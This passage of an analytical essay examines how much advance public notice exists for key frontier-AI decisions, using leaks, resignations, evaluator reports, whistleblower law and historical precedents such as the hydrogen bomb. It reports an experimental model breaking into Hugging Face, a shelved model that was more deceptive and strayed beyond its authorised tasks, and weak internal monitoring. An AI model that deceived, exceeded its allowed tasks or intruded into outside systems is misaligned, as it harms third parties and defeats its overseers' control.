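On 24 November 2026 Axios published a rare account of key decisions that were still open. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described the internal arguments over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

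The warning is useful because companies seldom announce a discussion like this before it has ended, and because one of the options is for them to keep their best models to themselves. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but outsiders would depend on leaks and evaluators to learn what the withheld models can do.

Readers can't judge who anonymous sources are. Mills spoke to two dozen people, which is a lot for a news story but a tiny part of two companies that employ thousands, and some of them worked elsewhere. Contented employees also have less reason to call a reporter. Her article is therefore good evidence that the arguments were happening, but weak evidence of how many people were on each side. The companies' replies support the claim that the arguments were happening, since neither of those she quotes denies it. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.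 Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The public therefore learned of the plan only after OpenAI had dropped it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

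A company is more willing to confirm that it held back a dangerous model than that it released one, so the stories companies confirm may make them look more careful than they are. This story may therefore overstate how well OpenAI's tests work. It appeared about seven weeks before OpenAI released a successor, which left time to ask what the company would have to fix first.

### Resignations

An employee who resigns in public gives up anonymity, which makes the warning easier to assess. Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he complained of unsafe practices and thought people underestimated AI's capabilities. Kanchwala, in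 *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before he would have gained the right to his stock options, so money was probably not his motive.

The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the number of views at 169 million, 28 times as many as for the resignation of Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Sacks's retort that Coxon had brought no new evidence was fair but limited.

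But the posts drew informative replies from people who still worked at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. A journalist could have spent months trying to get either admission. The admissions are evidence of what insiders believe, but insiders can be wrong, and people who were already worried about AI are more likely to take a job making it safe.

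Resignations are a poor way to learn about a particular decision. Coxon warned about the general direction of two companies, and his conscience determined when he spoke, rather than the date of a board meeting. From the next day he could no longer see what Anthropic was doing. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days later, but the timing doesn't show that Coxon prompted it. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and Amodei may have been writing for as long.

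### What the companies publish themselves

OpenAI itself disclosed in July that an experimental model had broken into Hugging Face. It deserves some credit for that, but the break-in would have been hard to hide because it had an outside victim. When an incident stays inside a company, there is no outside victim to report it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that after the disclosure, state and federal lawmakers from both parties called for legal action and investigations, so a late disclosure can still influence what happens next. But no one outside OpenAI knew about the decision to run that model under the safeguards of the time until the company had already made it.

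Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has checked several of them and found weaknesses that an ordinary reader could not have spotted. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about the risk that models automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small and the questions were crude. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

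The August report shows how a company can mislead without saying anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Someone who read only the public wording might reasonably have guessed 1.3. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

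### Documents that courts and regulators demand

Court exhibits can show what people at AI companies wrote when they did not expect strangers to read it. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public parts of a private diary that Greg Brockman kept in 2017, when the founders were discussing whether to turn their charity into a business. He wrote that doing so without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The court unsealed the entries in January 2026, almost seven years after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

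Lawyers show a court the passages they think will help them win. OpenAI complained that Musk's side had taken the diary out of context. An exhibit reliably shows what someone wrote on a certain day, but a diary entry may record a passing mood rather than a company's plan. The subject of a lawsuit also limits which documents come out. The parties in Musk's case were fighting over who controlled OpenAI and what its founders had promised, so they had little reason to produce documents about how it would handle its next model.

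Regulators can ask for newer material. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

Officials may learn a great deal from these demands while the public learns almost nothing. Federal law generally requires the FTC to keep what it obtains in an investigation confidential, unless the material later appears in a lawsuit or settlement. The agency was also looking for violations of consumer protection law. It could find that a company had exaggerated its safeguards, but it has no power to decide whether anyone should let AI systems design their successors. A congressional committee can publish what it obtains, so it would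 be a better source for a public debate.

News of a subpoena can mislead on its own, since a subpoena shows that officials have questions, not that a company broke the law. Maria Curi mentions in the Axios newsletter by Fried and Mills that Anthropic had clashed with senior members of the Trump administration earlier in the year, so some readers will wonder about the officials' motives.

### The promise of publication "without editorial control"

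Evaluators could in principle avoid most of these problems, because they see inside information, understand it, and can publish under their own names. They can also start early, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that until recently outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

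In September Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that an evaluator who had worked inside one of them might take its secrets to another. They were discussing whether to have staff watch the evaluators at work and whether to bar anyone from evaluating two companies at once.

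Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms until those firms understood its models better. OpenAI denied that it wanted to sign off on entire reports. It said it would remove secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

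The companies' change of position, if it was one, came before the story appeared. But reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so the companies may have known about the story in advance.

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It explained that the company could not itself publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some was commercially sensitive. News reports of the terms seemed to contradict each other. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it could still require METR to remove sensitive findings. Both were largely right, since METR could publish its conclusions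 but Anthropic could remove the evidence for them.

### What METR saw and could not print

Five days later METR published a review that showed what this arrangement can achieve. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

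METR had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, and could not have known it. METR corrected that impression without publishing the examples, which neither a court exhibit nor an anonymous source could easily have done, but readers have to take METR's word for it.

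On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerns perhaps the most important of the key decisions, how much AI research to hand over to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers.

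METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based on a combined score from many tests, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace did double, that would mean it would have been only 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

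Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its own findings depended on the removed evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

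Anthropic has a serious argument against publishing the evidence. If it shows how to make research go twice as fast, publishing it would help rivals do the same and intensify the race that Amodei says he wants to slow. But it would also help outsiders judge whether the true speedup is nearer 1.3 times or 3 times, and a legislator might respond very differently to those two figures. Reuters' sources had predicted this overlap between trade secrets and information about risk.

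The overlap is smaller for some other subjects. A description of weak security, for example, may embarrass a company, but it doesn't teach a rival how to train a better model. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents might slip out of control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it noted.

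Anthropic itself decided what to cut. In a lawsuit, a company can ask to keep an exhibit secret, but a judge decides whether it can. A neutral reader with similar power could have asked whether each cut protected a method or only Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic could also promise to release the evidence after a year, when it would be less useful to rivals. That would be too late to inform decisions made in 2026, but it would let outsiders check how good METR's judgement had been.

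A company can also influence an evaluation by limiting what it covers, without editing the report. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models safer and making them more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Many outsiders would have liked to know the answer, since Anthropic says that safety comes first.

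METR published quickly, within a week of finishing its work at Anthropic. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. This independent warning had still taken 113 days to reach the public.

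### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models. It acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's cuts. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. METR disclosed all this voluntarily, which is reassuring about METR, but it is less reassuring that the public depends on evaluators to volunteer such information.

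Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. This creates much the same conflict of interest as when a reporter is paid by someone in the story. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought money from a common fund or a government would be better.

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two others on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they are good choices but that their access falls short of what Altman promised on 12 September. He points out that evaluators get only what OpenAI considers necessary for each assessment, whereas Altman had spoken of access like an employee's.

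Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells them that her team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If OpenAI won't confirm it and they find no record, they can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits their conclusions. A newspaper could print her story if a second employee backed it up.

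The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. But the four months will end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the month they began. A finding that arrives after the release can influence only the next one, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

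### What insiders risk by speaking

Evaluators and reporters both need employees willing to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who remembered talk of selling the public on AGI, refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former employees from them.

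Employees have since become much more outspoken. According to Curi, pay packages for the best researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies largely let them say what they like on X. A company that had outbid Meta to hire a researcher would be reluctant to fire them.

By 1 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three had been involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that they published an open letter denying that they had mishandled anything and warning that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI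 replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the firings may make other employees less willing to talk. A researcher who used to discuss test results with friends at METR may now be unsure what counts as a breach, and the safest course is to say nothing. But seven weeks later, Mills still found more than two dozen people willing to talk.

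The law gives insiders some protection, mostly for talking to officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier companies from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large companies must also let employees report concerns anonymously internally.

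SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might well not have qualified, and the law does not protect posts on X or calls to a reporter anyway. It also would not protect a safety researcher who gave documents to an outside safety group, as OpenAI says its three employees did. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency office, normally within 15 days, but the public has no right to see those reports and will get only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

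At the federal level, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still only a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who report dangers or violations to federal agencies, Congress or their own managers, and employers could not make them sign the protection away. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company's shares began trading in November, because federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders.

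The European Union's rules go furthest. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a secure channel for reports. The directive also protects people who go to the press if they first told the authorities and got no proper response, usually within three months, or if they had good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. An engineer in Dublin could therefore have a legal defence for talking to a newspaper, while a colleague in San Francisco would not. But Anthropic and OpenAI do most of their frontier research in California, and a company may make its decision long before the three months are over.

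### How much warning the public had

The table gives the lead times for five decisions.

| Decision | How the public found out | Lead time | Still open at publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether OpenAI should have a for-profit arm (2019) | OpenAI announced it; court exhibits showed the earlier discussion in January 2026 | None for the decision; the discussion came out almost seven years late | No |
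| Whether OpenAI should run the experimental model that broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July 2026 | Negative, by an unknown number of days | No |
| Whether OpenAI should release GPT-6.1 Astra in October | The Wall Street Journal, 28 September 2026 | Negative, by an unknown number of days | No, though a successor was still about seven weeks away |
| What embedded evaluators may publish | Reuters, 13 October 2026 | At most 2 days for METR's access to Anthropic, and 34 days for OpenAI's agreements | Partly |
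| Whether Anthropic and OpenAI should keep their strongest models internal or stop training new ones | Axios, 24 November 2026 | Positive, but of unknown length | Yes |

In both cases where something was still undecided, reporters had found people willing to talk about an ongoing argument. The company's announcement and the court exhibits covered past events. This supports the advocates of journalism, although the only lead time measurable in weeks concerns a contract with evaluators, which OpenAI could renegotiate later.

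The decision to hand research over to AI does not fit in the table because it has no date. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's progress had sped up since October 2025, but this could have happened without any board vote. The public can learn how far the handover has gone, and perhaps object to the next step, but it can't get 60 days' notice of a gradual change.

The table also leaves out every decision that stayed secret. Suppose the companies made 100 key decisions in a year, and the public heard of five beforehand, 15 afterwards and 80 never. A count of published stories would show that the public had advance warning in 5 of 20 cases, or 25%, when the true figure was 5%. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a decision that a company announces months ahead seldom makes a scoop and may be overlooked.

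Researchers could estimate how many incidents reporters miss with the method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose evaluators find 20 serious incidents at a company, and reporters working separately find ten, including four of the evaluators' 20. Reporters have then found one in five of the evaluators' incidents. If they also find one in five of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. This estimate would be too low if reporters learned of some incidents from the evaluators, because the two lists would then overlap more than they would by chance.

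### What would settle the point

Each frontier company could give its evaluators a dated record of its key decisions, showing when discussion of each one began and when the company decided. The evaluators would check the record against internal messages and publish it two years later, and researchers could compare it with what newspapers had reported at the time. If the public had known about most of the decisions at least two months before they were made, that would suggest reporters and critics bring out internal discussions early enough for a debate. If most had come out afterwards or not at all, leaks and resignations would be too unreliable, and legislators would have a strong reason to make companies announce such decisions in advance.

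## Whether public debate came before the decision in earlier technologies

Advocates of citizens' assemblies and of journalism both assume that the public can influence a decision about a powerful technology if people hear about the decision in time. Those who would leave such decisions to experts and elected governments doubt that lay people could judge them, and Trump expects that a slow debate would help China. Governments faced decisions about the hydrogen bomb, gene splicing and genetically modified crops that the public might have debated first.

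### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 the United States detected the first Soviet test of an atomic bomb. Some American physicists, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what they thought, and the whole discussion was secret.

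The advisers met from 28 to 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but advised against an all-out effort to build it. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally because it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, since another country's test could probably be detected. The committee also asked the government to declassify enough information to make a public statement.

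Two days later Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado accidentally revealed the secret on a television programme about whether there was too much secrecy in atomic research (Wellerstein, 2021, *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*). He argued that there was not. As an example of what scientists were eager to give away, he said they wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The newspapers missed the remark until the Washington Post obtained a transcript and ran the story on its front page on 18 November.

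The five atomic energy commissioners had split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. But their chairman told President Truman on 9 November that all five considered public discussion inescapable, necessary and desirable (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). They added that a general discussion would give away no secrets, because the principles of the bomb were already well known. Senator Brien McMahon, who strongly favoured building the bomb, also urged Truman to take the question to the people.

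The historians Galison and Bernstein write that after the Post's story, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from speaking publicly about the bomb. He asked a committee of Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense for a recommendation. On 31 January 1950 they advised him to go ahead, and he agreed in a seven-minute meeting. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said he had told the Commission to "continue its work", which made the decision sound routine.

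How much warning the public had depends on which report one counts from.

| What the public could have heard | Date | Days before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's remark on television | 1 November 1949 | 91 |
| The Washington Post's report of it | 18 November | 74 |
| A newspaper column by the Alsop brothers about the secret discussions | Early January 1950 | About 28 |
| James Reston's front-page article in The New York Times | 17 January | 14 |
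| Truman's admission that he had a decision to make | 27 January | 4 |

Wellerstein dates the public debate from the Post's story. In *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official historians, Hewlett and Duncan, think Truman's order kept the bomb from becoming a public issue that month, and that Reston's article made it headline news. Their account fits lead time better, because Johnson had said that scientists were trying to build a bigger bomb, but not that the president had yet to decide whether they should, and Time treated his remark as "atomic gossip". The public therefore had about four weeks' notice at most, and most people probably had two.

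Truman told Lilienthal that he could have re-examined the question quietly if Senator Johnson had kept his mouth shut, but people were now so excited that he had no choice. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act. But Lilienthal had just argued against the bomb, and Truman may have found it convenient to blame Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had already told the government in secret that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the weapon. Truman found their later arguments sensible, and Galison and Bernstein consider his decision virtually inevitable. The publicity probably made him decide sooner, but there is little sign that he would have decided differently without it.

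The debate was also lopsided. Oppenheimer and the other advisers had to keep quiet, while the chemist Harold Urey and the financier Bernard Baruch, who held no government post, could argue for the bomb in public. Even inside the government, Truman kept the Joint Chiefs' criticism of the advisers' report from them, so they couldn't respond. Several of the bomb's opponents later blamed secrecy for their defeat.

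A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of the bomb and 18% against, but people in the same poll were almost evenly divided on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68% wanted to try for international control before going ahead and 23% did not, although most people expected the attempt to fail. The majority's position was fairly close to what Fermi and Rabi had proposed in October. On 10 March, Truman secretly approved preparations for producing the bomb, before anyone knew whether it would work.

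More publicity might not have helped if people had debated the wrong question. The physicist Leo Szilard opposed the bomb but did not want the public asked whether to build it. He thought people could not give "the right answer to the wrong question", and that they should first consider a general settlement with the Soviet Union. A citizens' assembly on AI could make the mistake he feared if it considered only whether America should slow down, and not what America might offer China in return.

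### Gene splicing, 1974–77

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Some of them feared that a bacterium carrying dangerous genes might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments until an international meeting had discussed them. Unlike Truman's advisers, Berg's group made the danger public before anyone had decided what to do about it. Leading researchers complied with the request.

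About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The organisers admitted more than a dozen journalists on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. This gave the reporters several days to understand a difficult subject and let the scientists argue without daily press coverage. But readers learned of the arguments only after the scientists had settled them. The organisers also limited the agenda to safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes.

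The meeting recommended that most experiments resume, with precautions to match the danger. The National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of America's medical research, turned this advice into guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. By then, the public had known about the problem for almost two years, but scientists had made nearly all the decisions.

On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on gene splicing, for which Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that an exposé in a local weekly newspaper helped bring about the hearing. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and for a board to review them.

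The city manager, James Sullivan, chose its members himself. His letter to the council (City of Cambridge (1976)) explained that he had rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and few who understood the subject had an open mind. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He instead appointed eight residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and three people with medical training (a public health nurse and two doctors). This was not a citizens' assembly, whose members would have been chosen by lot.

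According to Cambridge Day, the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for their laboratory plans. In December it recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra precautions, including the use of a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory.

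Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that scientists on both sides praised the board. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said it had exercised "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who favoured the research, had only one reservation, that the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary. Their praise counts against the view that lay people can't master a technical question. Lippmann might reply that after meeting twice a week for four months, the board's eight members were no longer ordinary members of the public.

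In February 1977 the council voted down the mayor's proposal for a total ban and unanimously adopted the board's recommendations, as Dalton describes in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. It also set up a permanent committee to oversee the experiments. The citizens had mostly endorsed what the scientists had already written. But the federal guidelines applied only to institutions that took federal money, whereas a city ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including private companies. In 1993, City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* still required all gene splicing in the city to follow the federal guidelines.

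Guidelines alone were easy to break. In May 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, announced that they had cloned the gene for insulin. They did not mention that they had accidentally breached the guidelines while doing so, and reporters did not know to ask about it.

Cambridge had time for all this partly because the delay did little harm. Harvard's laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, so Harvard lost nothing by waiting, though MIT already had some laboratories ready. The councillors also knew their power was limited. One of them, Barbara Ackerman, said that if scientists couldn't work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", the next town.

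### Genetically modified crops in Britain, 2003

The British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, and in the summer of 2003 it paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?". It tried to hear from anyone who wanted to speak, whereas Cambridge had asked eight people to study a question for months. A board independent of ministers ran the debate, and ministers told Parliament to expect its report by the end of September (Hansard's *HL Deb 08 September 2003 vol 652 cc91-2WA* (2003)).

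Estimates of the number of meetings range from 400 to 700, according to the Open University, and people sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. The website recorded nearly three million hits, but one visitor can produce dozens. Coghlan, in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, puts attendance at the meetings at 8,000 or more. That is a lot of discussion for a public consultation, but the forms amount to about one for every 1,600 people in Britain.

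More than half of those who took part opposed GM crops (GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops* (2003)). The industry's trade body replied that "public meetings do not equal public opinion" and that campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, according to GMWatch's *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. The trade body based that figure on a cluster analysis, which groups forms with similar answers. The figure may be too high, because people who oppose GM crops for the same reasons will give similar answers even without being organised. The trade body's chairman sat on the steering board and did not dissent from the board's report.

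The industry was evidently right on its larger point, however, that participants in the debate were more hostile to GM food than the country as a whole. A MORI survey commissioned straight afterwards by researchers who evaluated the debate found that 36% of people opposed GM food, although the questions were not identical (FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004)). One of the evaluators also complained that the organisers had been short of time and money.

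The steering board had expected this problem, so alongside the open meetings it set up ten small groups that excluded anyone who already knew a lot about GM crops or was involved in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate. The board concluded that people's attitudes hardened as they engaged more with the subject (Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003)). The open meetings are poor evidence for this, since people who already disliked GM crops had more reason to engage. The ten groups are better evidence because the same people gave their views twice, but the sample was small. People in these groups became more negative about GM crops, while people in Meta's forums came to think better of AI, so discussion does not always make people warm to a technology.

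The debate ended before the most important evidence was available. The government was waiting for the results of three years of farm trials, which were published in October, a month after the board's report. The results suggested that growing GM beet and oilseed rape was worse for wildlife than growing the ordinary crops, and that growing GM maize was better. In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, opposed the beet and rape, approved the maize with conditions, and refused a general ban.

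This decision matched the farm trials much more closely than it matched the debate. Three weeks later, Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it unprofitable. The opponents therefore got what they wanted that year through a company's commercial decision, after failing to persuade ministers. Public hostility may have made the conditions stricter or the market look worse, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the trials.

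### How the cases compare with AI

The table sets the cases beside the key decisions about AI.

| | Hydrogen bomb | Gene splicing in Cambridge | GM crops in Britain | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nearly total until the leak | Low | Low | High inside companies, with some disclosure |
| Who decided | One president | Nine councillors | A few ministers | A few executives and officials |
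| Competition | Soviet Union | Nearby towns and other universities | Trade pressure, mainly from the US | Other companies and China |
| Reversibility | Very low once both powers had the bomb | High for the rules, low for an escaped organism | High for a licence, lower for genes that spread to other plants | High for a delayed release, low for a system that escapes control |
| Time between public notice and decision | Two to four weeks | Over seven months from the first hearing | About nine months from the start of the debate | From less than nothing to a few weeks, where known |

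The hydrogen bomb is the earlier technology most like AI in its secrecy and competition. A few insiders know the most about the danger, and those who want to continue say that a rival will otherwise get there first. That fear was reasonable for the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet Union began a high-priority programme at about the same time as the United States. Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted the pledge Fermi and Rabi had in mind. A similar pledge on AI would be harder to check, because other countries can detect the radioactive material from a hydrogen bomb explosion, whereas training a forbidden model in an ordinary data centre leaves no such trace.

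The commissioners' remark that discussion would give away no secrets also applies in part to AI. A company can tell people that it is considering whether to let its models design their successors, and still withhold the method to protect trade secrets. Protecting those secrets is therefore a poor reason to hide the decision.

Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, told Truman that a decision not to build something is easier to reverse than a decision to build it at full speed. This argument for caution could also be used about AI, since a company that delays a model in May can still release it in July. The argument is weaker in a race, because the delay may give a rival a lead that the company can't make up.

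In both gene splicing and AI, people doing the work raised the alarm, in Berg's letter and in the AI employees' letter of July 2026. But the biologists stopped the riskiest experiments first and discussed them afterwards, whereas the AI employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Stopping was also easier for the biologists, who had no shareholders to answer to for the lost months. The US government funded much of their research and could attach conditions to the money. Anthropic and OpenAI get most of their money from customers and investors.

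A town can refuse permission for a data centre, much as Cambridge could refuse a laboratory. But Ackerman's point about Belmont would apply more strongly, because a company can build in another state or country and still serve customers in the town that refused it.

"GM Nation?" is the nearest precedent for Landemore's plan to consult people through chatbots. Even if 100 million people replied, a company that disliked the result could say, as the GM industry did, that the participants did not represent the public. Organisers could prepare for this objection by putting the same questions to a random sample at the same time.

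Three cases are too few to prove much. Only the hydrogen bomb involved both strict secrecy and a dangerous foreign rival, so the comparison can't show whether secrecy or rivalry cut the debate short. Adding a fourth case could also change the conclusion. In 1971, after a long and open argument, the US Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already flying theirs. This suggests that a democracy can turn down a technology while its rivals press ahead, at least when the technology is an airliner and not a weapon. Famous cases are also unusual, because historians seldom write about decisions that nobody argued over.

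Still, debate did not clearly reverse what the decision-makers were inclined to do in any of the three cases, and that may be significant. Truman went ahead, and ministers followed the results of their farm trials. The citizens of Cambridge had the most influence, and they used it to add safeguards to research they allowed. If AI follows the same pattern, supporters of a ban should expect less from a public debate than people who want conditions, such as an outside evaluator with the power to halt the work.

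### What would settle the point

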